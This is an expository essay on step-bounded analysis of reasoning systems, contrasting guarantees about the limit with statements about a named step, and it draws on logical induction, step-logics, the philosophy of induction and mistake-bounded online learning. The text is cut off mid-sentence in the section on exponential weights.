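# What a reasoning system does after n steps: step-bounded analysis and its limits

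## Statements about the limit and statements about step n

Step-bounded analysis is the study of what a reasoning system has concluded, or how well it is doing, after a stated number of computational steps. It draws on logic, computability theory and artificial intelligence. A typical question is whether a theorem-proving program has proved a given theorem by step 500. Most of the theory of idealised reasoners instead concerns what a reasoner believes once it has drawn every conclusion open to it, or where its beliefs settle if it runs forever, and usually leaves out how long this takes. For example, logical inductors, which are sequences of probabilities for logical sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit, have many good properties in the limit.

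Here, a reasoning system is a starting state and an update rule. Each step applies the rule to the current state to produce the next one. B_n is the set of sentences that the system has concluded at step n. It is a definite set only if the rule determines every choice, including which of several available inferences comes first. An instruction such as "draw some valid inference" does not determine B_5.

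Many of the systems in this literature prove sentences in a formal theory. A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of sentences in that language called axioms, and rules for inferring sentences from other sentences. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence is a theorem.

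### Two provers that agree in the limit

Picture an endless row of dominoes, and let P0 be the sentence "domino 0 falls", P1 the sentence "domino 1 falls", and so on. The theory has one axiom, P0, and one rule, which allows the inference from each sentence to the next. The *chain prover* holds P0 at step 0 and then applies the rule once per step to its newest sentence. So at every step n:

B_n = {P0, P1, …, Pn}

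The *delayed prover* has the same theory and the same rule, but it holds only P0 through step 1,000,000. It adds P1 at step 1,000,001 and then continues like the chain prover.

Both systems eventually prove every Pi, and neither ever proves anything else. Any statement about the set of all conclusions a system ever reaches is therefore true of both or false of both. At step 5, however, the chain prover holds six sentences and the delayed prover holds one. The two systems would agree in the limit for any finite delay, not just a million steps.

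### Four forms of claim

An *eventual guarantee* places a conclusion somewhere in the future. For every i there is a step N such that the system holds Pi at step N and at every later step:

∀i ∃N ∀n ≥ N: Pi ∈ B_n

This is true of the chain prover, with N = i, and of the delayed prover, with N = i + 1,000,000 (or N = 0 for P0, which it has from the start). But those values come from the descriptions of the two systems, and someone who has only the guarantee knows that N exists but not what its value is.

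A *rate guarantee* supplies the missing number as a function of i:

There is a computable function r such that ∀i ∀n ≥ r(i): Pi ∈ B_n

A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops with the correct value. Whenever an eventual guarantee holds, some function takes each i to a suitable N, so asking for a computable rate adds only the requirement that a program can calculate some such function. For the chain prover, r(i) = i works, and for the delayed prover, r(i) = i + 1,000,000 does. The second function is also a correct rate for the chain prover, because a rate is only an upper limit on the wait, so a loose rate doesn't distinguish the two systems.

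In a *step-n statement* the step is a named number, and no quantifier over steps remains. For n = 5:

Chain prover: B_5 = {P0, P1, P2, P3, P4, P5}
Delayed prover: B_5 = {P0}

Statements about step n can also establish what a prover lacks at that step. At step 5, the chain prover lacks P6 and the delayed prover lacks P1, which neither an eventual guarantee nor a rate could establish. But nothing about step 6 follows from B_5 alone, since a third prover could copy the chain prover up to step 5 and then stop for good. To cover every step, one has to prove that for all n and i, Pi is in B_n exactly when i ≤ n.

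The last form, a *cumulative bound*, caps the total number of errors. Let e_k be 1 if the system makes an error at step k and 0 if it does not. Then for some fixed number C:

∀n: e_0 + e_1 + … + e_n ≤ C

Whether a prover satisfies the bound depends on what counts as an error. If an error is a false conclusion, both provers satisfy it with C = 0, since all the dominoes do fall. If an error is a step at which P5 is missing, the chain prover makes 5 errors and the delayed prover makes 1,000,005. If an error is a step k at which Pk is not ready, the chain prover makes none, while the delayed prover makes one at every step from 1 onward, so it doesn't satisfy the bound for any C.

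In the second of these counts, the cap also limits how late the missing steps can occur, because neither prover ever drops a sentence, so the missing steps all come first. A system that can lose P5 and regain it might satisfy a cap of five and still have its last lapse at step ten billion.

### Guarantees that have no rate

For the two provers, we can easily turn an eventual guarantee into a rate by running the system and noting the step at which Pi appears. The halting problem shows that some eventual guarantees have no computable rate.

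The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, we could build a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H answers about this case is wrong, so H cannot exist. We can always find out whether a program stops within n steps, however, by running it for n steps.

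Another example is a reasoner that keeps a current answer for every program, either "stops" or "runs for ever". Every answer starts as "runs for ever". The reasoner runs all the programs side by side and changes an answer to "stops" when that program stops. Each answer is eventually right and then stays right, so the eventual guarantee holds. But no computable rate r gives, for each program p, a step by which the answer on p is final. If one did, running the reasoner for r(p) steps and reading off the answer would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. There is still a cumulative bound on revisions, because the reasoner changes its answer about any given program at most once.

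Kohlenbach and Safarik (2013), in *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis*, ordered guarantees about convergent sequences of numbers by strength. A computable rate of convergence is stronger than a computable bound on fluctuations, meaning the number of separate times the sequence moves by more than some chosen amount. A rate always yields such a bound, because it gives a step after which no more fluctuations occur. A bound does not always yield a rate. Their example is the Specker sequence, a computable sequence of fractions between 0 and 1 that moves in only one direction and has no computable rate of convergence. Because it never turns back, it cannot make more than eight separate moves of over an eighth within that interval. The number of large moves is therefore easy to bound, but no program can compute, for every chosen size, a step after which all moves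 are smaller. Kohlenbach and Safarik also point out that some computable convergent sequences lack even a computable bound on fluctuations, which leaves only the guarantee that they eventually converge.

### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, usually does not model reasoning in steps. Its standard systems imply *logical omniscience*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* defines to mean that an agent knows everything that follows logically from any set of sentences it knows.

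Two principles are enough to produce this. The first is that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. The second is that an agent who knows "if A then B" and knows A also knows B. Suppose an agent knows A, and B follows logically from A. Then "if A then B" is a theorem, so the agent knows it by the first principle and knows B by the second, however long the proof from A to B is. An agent of this kind that knows P0, and knows for each domino that its fall topples the next, already knows that domino 1,000,000 falls. The chain prover and the delayed prover are therefore indistinguishable under these principles, even at step 0.

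Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is the founding text of the field, recognised that a person who knows that p may fail to see that p entails q, particularly if the two are complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first remedy was to keep the logic but call the position of someone who knows p and denies q "indefensible". Critics replied that the fault lies in the person's limited capacities, not in the proposition. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) object on physical grounds that no realisable agent could see all the consequences of its information.

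*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats the problem as one of balance, in which the modelled agent should derive no more than a real agent with limited time and memory could, but still everything we can reasonably expect of it. Simply removing the agent's logic would therefore not work. Counting steps is one way to strike the balance. For example, we can reasonably expect the chain prover to have six sentences at step 5.

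By the mid-1980s several logicians had proposed agents with weaker reasoning powers. Drapkin and Perlis, in *Step-Logics*, a 1986 paper from the University of Maryland, objected that these proposals shrank the set of conclusions but kept the idea of a final set. Kurt Konolige, for instance, allowed his agents almost any rules of inference, however weak, but assumed that they had already drawn every conclusion those rules allow. In the domino example, even a rule as weak as "from each sentence infer the next" gives the whole infinite list at once when P0 is closed under it, for both provers. In the systems of Hector Levesque and of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, an agent may fail to notice a contradiction, which is more realistic, but it still draws its conclusions instantly.

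### Why the step matters

In the first of Drapkin and Perlis's two cases, Nell is in the path of an onrushing train and someone has to work out how to save her. If the planner takes hours, it makes no difference how good the plan is. A guarantee that the planner eventually finds a plan is true but useless here, because the rescue depends on whether the plan is ready at an earlier step than the one at which the train arrives. Calculating first whether there is time to plan doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation also takes time and, as Drapkin and Perlis remark, may itself take too long.

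In the second case, two agents, A and B, are told to find out whether a conclusion C is true, and each is able to derive it. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other must already have done so, and stops working, so neither ever derives it. A has mistaken "there is a step at which B has C" for "B has C now". Even the first claim was true only if B kept working, and B has stopped because it made the same mistake about A.

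A third puzzle, which goes back to John McCarthy, shows that someone's failure to reach a conclusion can be evidence. In the version in Drapkin and Perlis's *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, a king has three white cards and two black ones. He discards two unseen and places one behind each of three wise men, who sit in a line facing the same way. The man at the back sees the two cards in front of him, the middle man sees only the front man's card, and the front man sees none. They have thirty minutes to work out the colours of their own cards. After twenty-nine minutes of silence, the front man announces that his card is white.

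The man at the front reasons that if he and the middle man both had black cards, the man at the back would have known his own card was white and said so. He did not speak, so at least one of the two cards in front of him is white. The middle man could work this out as well, and if he had seen a black card in front of him, he would have known his own was white. He was silent too, so the front man's card must be white. Each stage needs a premise about what another reasoner would have concluded *by now*, and one second of silence would not support such a premise. If the wise men were logically omniscient, the front man could draw his conclusion from the others' silence at once, and the twenty-nine minutes would be unnecessary.

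Another, more basic reason to distrust limits is that a reasoner may not have one. *Stop the World—I Want to Think* (Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller, 1991) gives the example of a belief about the current time. A reasoner that tracks its own steps believes "it is now step 5" at step 5 and has to give that belief up at step 6. No eventual guarantee is true of any sentence in that series, although a step-n statement about each is trivial. The same is true of a provisional conclusion that the reasoner withdraws when contrary evidence comes in.

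Drapkin and Perlis separate two kinds of theorem about a logic. The usual ones are "asymptotic", meaning that they establish properties of the limiting case. Drapkin and Perlis want theorems about what an agent may know within a finite time, "whether that be 10 seconds, or 10 years". They count a theory as successful if, for any sentence and any step, one can either prove that the agent has the sentence at that step or prove that it does not. They do not require the theory to settle whether the agent *ever* has the sentence. A program could settle that for propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") by checking truth tables, but no program can do so for predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some".

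Perlis and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on faster processors to make reasoning time negligible: some problems are undecidable, so the reasoner never finishes at any speed; arbitrarily fast planning is very doubtful as a forecast about hardware; and people themselves take account of time as they reason, for example by comparing fewer prices when they need to buy something soon. The first reason is the strongest because it does not depend on the hardware. The second needs some care, because a faster processor does make some slow systems fast enough. At a billion steps a second, the delayed prover's idle period lasts a thousandth of a second, which still leaves time to act before the train arrives. If the delay were 10^30 steps, the same processor would need about 32 trillion years to get through it, although every guarantee about what the prover eventually does would still be true.

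## What a guarantee about the limit leaves open

Logical induction has many eventual guarantees, so it is a good case for examining what such guarantees establish about a particular step. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out to describe good reasoning about logical facts that a reasoner has not yet had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience. If the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* instead allows the probabilities to be wrong at first and requires them to improve.

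### A market in sentences

Their reasoner runs for an endless series of days and publishes a price for every sentence each day. A day is one step, although the reasoner may do more computing on later days. The price of the sentence φ on day n, written price_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program can compute, and we can read it as a probability. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its published price.

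The facts come from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite set D_n of sentences on each day n and never drops a sentence. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The chain prover and the delayed prover are also deductive processes, with D_n = B_n. The *plausible worlds* on day n are the assignments of true or false to every sentence that make everything in D_n true and respect "and", "or" and "not". Worlds in which domino 5 stays standing are not plausible from day 5 onwards with the chain prover, but remain plausible until day 1,000,005 with the delayed prover.

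A *trader* is a program that outputs a strategy each day for how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. An *efficient* trader's running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly. Without this rule, a trader could profit from some sentences whatever price the reasoner set. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more always profits. But a continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

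A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. More exactly, the values of its cash and shares, calculated each day in every plausible world, have a lower bound but no upper bound over all days. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a *logical inductor*, relative to a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

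Suppose a market prices P5 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the chain prover is the deductive process, the trader is never down by more than $2, the amount it has paid after four days for shares that might still be worthless. On day 5 the prover adds P5, so every share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market is therefore not a logical inductor. If the delayed prover is the deductive process, the trader could be down by $500,002 before it makes a profit. That loss is still finite, so the market fails the criterion here too. Because the criterion treats all finite bounds on losses alike, it does not distinguish a short delay from a long one.

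### What holds in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of every logical inductor converge: for each φ, price_n(φ) approaches a limiting value, price_∞(φ). If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents per round trip. Because the trader never holds more than one share, its risk stays below a dollar while its profits grow without limit. If it instead bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it would still profit on every batch, but the amount at risk would also grow without limit, so this would not count as exploitation. A continuous and efficient strategy can approximate the one-share strategy, so the prices of a logical inductor cannot swing forever.

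The limiting prices are also *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Every theorem's price converges to 1, and the price of every sentence the theory refutes converges to 0. If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to produce the theorem and for the price to settle, then buy a share every day and make five cents on each. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, argues from convergence and coherence that a logical inductor approximates a belief state consistent with its background theory. These two properties don't establish how good the approximation is on a given day.

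Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner could be certain that a program will output 0, and also certain that it will output 1, until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. A reasoner can also easily reach probability 1 on all the theorems and nothing else by starting every sentence at 0, searching through all possible proofs, and raising a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof.

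They therefore also prove theorems about what they call *timely* learning. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on, then price_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, if the delayed prover is the deductive process, then on all sufficiently late days n the sentence Pn costs more than 99 cents on day n, a million days before the prover adds it. This is a great improvement on waiting for proofs. But the guarantee is still only eventual, even though it mentions day n, because it doesn't bound when the "sufficiently late days" begin.

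### Any finite number of days can be wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove *closure under finite perturbations* for logical inductors. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor whose prices on day 23 are all set to zero is still a logical inductor, even though it assigns probability zero to 1 + 1 = 2 that day.

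The reason is easiest to see when each day's prices are zero for all but a finite list of sentences. If an efficient trader exploits the altered market, we can build a second trader that exploits the original one. The second trader stores the altered prices for the changed days and reacts to those instead of the real ones. It makes no trades on the changed days, and on all other days it makes the same trades as the first trader at the same prices. The two traders' wealth therefore differs only by the trades of finitely many days, which are worth a limited amount in any world. So if the first trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, the second does too.

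The criterion alone therefore does not fix any price on any named day. For any sentence, day and fraction between 0 and 1, some logical inductor has that price for that sentence on that day. We could also choose the prices for every day up to day 10^30. If P0 cost nothing on all those days, a trader that bought one share a day would make 10^30 dollars, which the criterion allows because the sum is finite. For the same reason, no finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor. Any such record could be the beginning of a logical inductor or of a market that prices P0 at zero forever after.

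### A concrete algorithm

Many different markets satisfy the criterion, but any particular one has a definite price for each sentence on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one such algorithm, LIA. It lists all the efficient traders and admits one more each day, so trader k makes no trades before day k. It runs each trader with a range of budgets, gives less weight to traders further down the list, and adds up all their orders to form a single combined trader. It then searches possible tables of prices for one at which the combined trader's orders for day n gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is at most 1, the combined trader makes at most a dollar in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

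LIA becomes a concrete system only once we have fixed the order of the traders and the order in which it tries the price tables. These choices can make a large difference to its prices on a given day. Let the chain prover be the deductive process. Suppose that trader 1 buys one share of P0 every day at whatever price, and that traders 2 to 8 never trade. Trader 1 has a weight of 1/2, so the combined trader buys half a share a day. If P0 is true, half a share bought at price p gains (1 − p)/2, and LIA has to keep this gain to 2^−n or less. So for every day n up to 8:

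price_n(P0) ≥ 1 − 2^(1−n)

On day 1 this allows any price. On day 2 the price must be at least 50 cents, and on day 8 it must be more than 99 cents.

Now suppose that the list begins with a hundred traders that never trade. LIA gives a price of zero to every sentence that does not appear in the combined trader's orders, so the price of P0 is zero on day 8 and on every other day up to day 100. Both versions of LIA are logical inductors, and in both the price of P0 tends to $1. The criterion does not determine the price on day 8 in either version, so we have to calculate it from the list of traders. For a realistic list, this would take an enormous amount of computing.

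### No program can supply the missing dates

Once we have a concrete logical inductor, we might hope to turn its eventual guarantees into rate guarantees. Let f be a function that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day. Suppose that whenever φ is a theorem,

price_n(φ) > 1 − ε for all n > f(φ, ε).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that f is not computable if the theory is strong enough to represent computable functions, as Peano arithmetic is.

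The proof works by showing that a computable f would allow us to decide, for any sentence φ, whether φ is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory of this strength. We would run two searches side by side. One search goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. The other goes through all days n and positive whole numbers b, looking for a missed deadline:

n > f(φ, 1/b) and price_n(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b

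If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and no deadline is missed because f is correct about theorems. If φ is not a theorem, no proof exists, so the procedure works only if it is certain to find a missed deadline.

Here the proof relies on *non-dogmatism*, another property of logical inductors: if the theory does not prove φ, then the limiting price of φ is below 1. So for some b, the price stays below 1 − 1/b from some day onwards, including on days after f(φ, 1/b). Without non-dogmatism, the price of an unprovable sentence might also approach 1, and both searches might run for ever. Computable rates are easy to get if non-dogmatism isn't required. For example, a reasoner that prices every sentence at $1 from the first day has a computable rate for theorems, but its prices don't distinguish theorems from other sentences.

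Non-dogmatism follows from the criterion. Suppose that φ has no proof but its price tends to 1. A trader can sell one share when the price passes 50 cents, another when it passes 75 cents, another when it passes 87.5 cents, and so on. On each sale, the trader risks only the gap between the price and the dollar it will owe if φ is true, so its total risk is at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or one dollar. Since φ has no proof, some worlds in which φ is false always remain plausible. In those worlds the trader keeps everything it was paid, and that amount grows without limit as it sells more shares, so it exploits the market.

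The argument requires f to return a day even for sentences that are not theorems, since otherwise the search for a missed deadline could get stuck. So the argument does not rule out a program that waits for a proof of φ and only then returns a day. But that program would not help with unproved sentences, which are the ones logical induction is for.

### What an undated guarantee is worth

How much this matters depends on whether we want a theorem about the limit to guide practical work. In computer science, such theorems often encourage practical work because past ones have proved useful. A polynomial-time algorithm, for example, is often usable or leads to one that is. It is hard to take the same encouragement from a guarantee with no computable rate. However long we run a logical inductor, there is no general method for checking whether a given price is already close to its limit. Timely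 learning doesn't fill this gap, because it too begins on an unspecified day. On this view, the existence of logical inductors is weak evidence that anyone could build a practical version.

One reply is that no learner converges equally fast on everything. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million observations, no method can use those observations to tell them apart. Bayesian inference, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it as evidence comes in, can take longer to settle on the truth when the true hypothesis starts with a low probability. Structural risk minimisation, a machine learning technique that trades off fit to the data against the complexity of the hypothesis, can need far more data when the true pattern is complex. People don't usually reject either method for these reasons. It was also not obvious in advance that one computable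 procedure could have all the limiting properties of a logical inductor, and proving a weak property is often a necessary step towards proving a stronger one.

I think the reply is right that the waiting time must vary from case to case, but the uncomputability result also shows that no program can compute the waiting time from the sentence. The chain prover also takes longer to reach later dominoes, but the formula r(i) = i gives the wait for each one. Likewise, in structural risk minimisation, a formula gives a sufficient number of examples once we know how complex the true pattern is. The comparison therefore justifies slow convergence in hard cases, but not the lack of any formula for the waiting time.

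A better defence is that the lack of a formula is unavoidable too. The proof uses only three facts about the prices: a program can compute them, they tend to 1 on theorems, and they do not tend to 1 on anything else. Any reasoner with these properties will lack a computable rate if the theory is strong enough. To get dates, we would have to give up one of the properties or consider a narrower range of sentences. Otherwise, we can ask for a different guarantee, such as a cap on how much each trader can win. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They expect a trade-off between a logical inductor's running time and the speed at which its prices converge, and they leave measuring it as an open problem.

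### The same gap in the philosophy of induction

The problem is older than logical induction. In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended inductive reasoning by its behaviour in the long run. Suppose that the proportion of ravens that are black tends to some limit as we observe more ravens. Someone who always estimates this limit by the proportion observed so far will eventually get as close to it as we like and stay there. But so will someone who answers "zero" for the first billion ravens and then switches to the observed proportion. Infinitely many rules have the same long-run behaviour, and they can start with any answers, just as a logical inductor can start with any prices.

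Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, tries to constrain the short run by requiring more than bare convergence. The question is whether all ravens are black, and after each observation a method answers "yes" or "no" or suspends judgment. Ideally, convergence would be *uniform*, meaning that a single sample size guarantees the right answer in every possible case. No method can achieve this, even if we assume that any non-black raven will turn up sooner or later, because it may turn up just after whatever sample size we choose. Under that assumption, a method can still offer an eventual guarantee, which means that it converges in every case but the sample size it needs may differ from case to case. Lin also considers *stability*, which requires that a method never abandon the true answer after giving it.

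Stability constrains a method at every sample size. Suppose that a method answers "no" after ten black ravens. If all ravens are black, it must switch to "yes" at some point to converge, say after fifty. But suppose the first fifty ravens are black and the fifty-first is white. Then "no" was true all along, and the method abandoned it after fifty ravens, so it is not stable. The same argument works with other numbers, so a stable method that converges in every case never answers "no" while all the ravens it has seen are black, however many it has seen.

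Lin is mainly interested in a harder problem, in which there may be a non-black raven that nobody ever observes. No method can be right both in that case and in the case where all ravens are black, because the observations are identical. Lin therefore asks for convergence *almost everywhere*, which allows failures only in a set of cases that is negligible in a precise topological sense. Lin also requires that no other method converge in all the same cases and more. Lin proves that stable methods can meet both conditions, and that every stable method that meets them follows ordinary induction rather than its opposite or scepticism.

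To conclude that we ought to use such a method, we also need Lin's premise that the best methods achieve the highest kind of convergence available. Someone who cares more about being right soon than about never giving up a true belief could reject that premise. Stability also doesn't limit how long a method takes to reach the right answer. In the easier problem, a method could suspend judgment for the first million ravens, and from then on answer "no" if it has seen a non-black raven and "yes" if it has not. This method is stable and converges in every case, but like the delayed prover it makes no progress for its first million steps.

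## Bounding the number of errors instead of their dates

We can often prove a cap on the number of errors a system makes without knowing when it will make them. The *halving algorithm* is a simple example. In each round, a learner answers a yes-or-no question and then finds out the right answer. It can consult 1,024 predictors, one of which is always right, but it doesn't know which. The algorithm keeps a list of the predictors that have made no errors so far and gives their majority answer. Whenever that answer is wrong, the algorithm removes at least half of the list, because at least half of the predictors on it were wrong too. The first error leaves at most 512 predictors, the second at most 256, and the tenth only the one that is always right. So the algorithm makes at most ten errors, however many rounds there are.

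These errors can come at any time. An adversary who chooses the questions could ask a billion that all the predictors answer correctly, and then ten that each split the list in half. The learner would then make all ten of its errors on those last ten questions.

We can learn more from the algorithm's state than from the cap. If all the predictors still on the list agree about today's question, today's answer must be right, because the perfect predictor is one of them. If the algorithm has already made ten errors, it will never make another. But we can only learn these things by running the algorithm and looking at its list.

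The cap of ten can sometimes be lowered. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) explains that the smallest cap any learner can guarantee is the *Littlestone dimension* of the set of predictors. This is the largest number d for which an adversary can ask d questions in a row, declare either answer right each time, and still have some predictor in the set that fits all the answers. It is at most log₂ of the number of predictors, which is 10 for 1,024 predictors, but it can be much lower. Suppose each predictor answers "yes" to exactly one question, a different one for each predictor. A learner can then answer "no" until the right answer is "yes", and that single error identifies the perfect predictor.

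### From a total to a single round

A cap on the total also tells us something about a single round, if we pick the round at random. Out of T rounds, at most ten contain an error, so the chance that a randomly chosen round contains one is at most

10/T

This is 1% for 1,000 rounds and one in 100,000 for a million rounds. We don't need to assume anything about where the questions come from, because all the randomness is in our choice of round. But that choice must be independent of the questions. If we care about round 500 because a lot of money depends on it, and the adversary knows this, the learner may well make an error in that round.

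### Infinitely many predictors

With infinitely many predictors, there may be no cap on the number of errors. Suppose each predictor has its own number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" only when asked about a larger number. The adversary first asks about 1/2 and declares the learner's answer wrong. This leaves either the predictors with numbers below 1/2 or those with numbers above it. The adversary then asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, declares the learner wrong again, and so on. The learner makes an error in every round, although after each round some predictor still fits all the answers the adversary has declared correct.

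One solution is to give the predictors unequal weights and let the cap depend on the weight of the right one. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, does this for programs that predict a sequence of bits (zeros and ones). A program K bits long starts with a weight of 2^−K, and the programming language is chosen so that the weights add up to at most 1. The prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after each bit.

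Suppose a 100-bit program predicts every bit correctly and with certainty. The weighted average then gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−100, however long the sequence is. This probability is the product of the probabilities the average gave to each bit in turn. Each time the average gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times. The halving algorithm's cap fits the same pattern, because 1,024 equally weighted predictors have a weight of 2^−10 each.

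If the sequence is partly random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will often guess the next bit wrongly. So we should instead measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Let p_t be the true probability that bit t is a 1, let m_t be Solomonoff's prediction, and let K be the length of a program that computes the true probabilities. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a bound on the expected total squared error:

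E[(m_1 − p_1)² + (m_2 − p_2)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35K

For a 100-bit program the total is at most about 35. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to it, so the expected number of such errors is below 3,500. But no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions. The bound holds after any number of observations, but it doesn't establish what a real system will have worked out after a given number of computational steps.

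### A cap on each trader's profit

The logical induction algorithm LIA is computable, and its correctness proof contains a cumulative bound. Garrabrant and colleagues' TradingFirm subroutine builds LIA's combined trader. It includes a copy of each trader k for every budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3, …), weights that copy by 2^−(k+b), and scales down the copy's orders where necessary to keep it within its budget.

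A second subroutine, MarketMaker, searches for the day's prices. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Since the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. MarketMaker only approximates those prices with fractions, so the combined trader can still gain up to 2^−n dollars on day n.

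These facts let us cap each trader's profit on every day. For a given day and plausible world, let G(k,b) be the total gain up to that day, before weighting, of trader k's copy with budget b.

- The combined trader's total gain is less than 1 dollar.
- No copy can lose more than its budget, so the weighted losses of all the other copies come to at most 2 dollars. This is the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is 1 × 2.
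- Trader k's copy can therefore contribute less than 1 + 2 = 3 dollars to the total.

Its contribution is 2^−(k+b) × G(k,b), so:

G(k,b) < 3 × 2^(k+b)

The same limit applies to trader k's own gains from day k onwards, as long as its losses always stay below b dollars, because TradingFirm then doesn't need to scale down the trader's orders.

This becomes a statement about prices if the chain prover supplies the theorems and trader 10 buys one share of P5 on each day that the price is 90 cents or less. (To keep its strategy continuous, it buys a fraction of a share at prices between 90 and 95 cents.) TradingFirm first includes trader 10 on day 10, when the prover has already proved P5, so the trader can't lose money and a budget of b = 1 is enough. The trader earns at least 10 cents for each day that P5 costs 90 cents or less, but its total gain always stays below 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 dollars.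 So from day 10 onwards, P5 costs 90 cents or less on fewer than 61,440 days.

As with the halving algorithm, we don't know which days these are, but we can pick a day at random. To be sure that the chance of picking an underpriced day is below 1%, we would need to choose from about six million days. The cap holds for LIA but not for logical inductors in general, whose prices can be wrong on any finite number of days.

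### Valid bounds that are useless

If the same trader were in position 1,000 on the list instead of position 10, the limit on its profit would be 3 × 2^1001 dollars, and the cap on underpriced days would be about 6 × 10^302. This cap is correct but useless, because the first T days can't contain more than T underpriced days anyway, and the cap doesn't improve on that until T exceeds 6 × 10^302.

The bound is much better if the trader starts with one dollar and buys as many shares as it has dollars, instead of always buying one share. Each underpriced day then multiplies its wealth by at least 1.1. If this trader is in position 10, its wealth must stay below 6,145 dollars. Since 1.1^92 is more than 6,145, there can be at most 91 underpriced days. In position 1,000, the same calculation gives at most 7,291 days. The bound now depends on the logarithm of the trader's weight, as in Solomonoff's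 theory.

The order of the list still matters a great deal. There are about 2^100 programs of up to 100 bits, so if we list traders by program length, a trader with a 100-bit program could be in a position near 2^100. The cap would then be about 9 × 10^30 days, even if the trader reinvests its profits. We could instead give each program a weight based on its length, as Solomonoff did. The argument above still works as long as the weights add up to at most 1, and a 100-bit trader that reinvests would then cap the number of underpriced days at 746. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on whether the traders that detect important mistakes have large weights, and a proof that the market is a logical inductor doesn't show whether they do.

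### Why the cap must depend on the trader

No single cap can hold for all traders. On any given day, LIA gives a nonzero price to only a finite number of sentences, so on day 100 some theorem has a price of zero. A trader with that theorem and that date written into its program can buy a million shares for free, and it will have a million dollars once the prover outputs the theorem. The same method works for any amount of money. The million-dollar trader doesn't exceed its individual cap, because it has to be in position 18 or later, where the cap is already above a million dollars.

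This trader profits by using a fact that may take a very long time to prove. No reasoner can have worked out every such fact by day 100, so the profit doesn't show that LIA reasons badly. A uniform cap would rule out ordinary ignorance as well as avoidable mistakes.

The trader in the example buys only sentences that the prover has already proved, so the example covers only underpricing after a proof is found. No program can take any sentence and any margin and, if the sentence is a theorem, cap the total number of days on which its price is too low by that margin, including days before its proof. The reason is the same as for dates. An unprovable sentence would eventually be underpriced on more days than the cap allows, so we could use the program to decide which sentences are theorems.

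### When no predictor is perfect

If no predictor is perfect, the halving algorithm may remove them all. The *exponential weights* algorithm avoids this by reducing the weight of a predictor that makes an error instead of removing it. All predictors start with a weight of 1, and each error multiplies a predictor's weight by e^−η, where η is a small positive number. In each round, the learner picks a predictor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies its answer.

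We can no longer cap the number of errors, because all the predictors may be bad. Instead, we cap the learner's *regret*, which is its expected number of errors minus the number made by the best predictor. With N predictors and T rounds, a suitable choice of η guarantees that:

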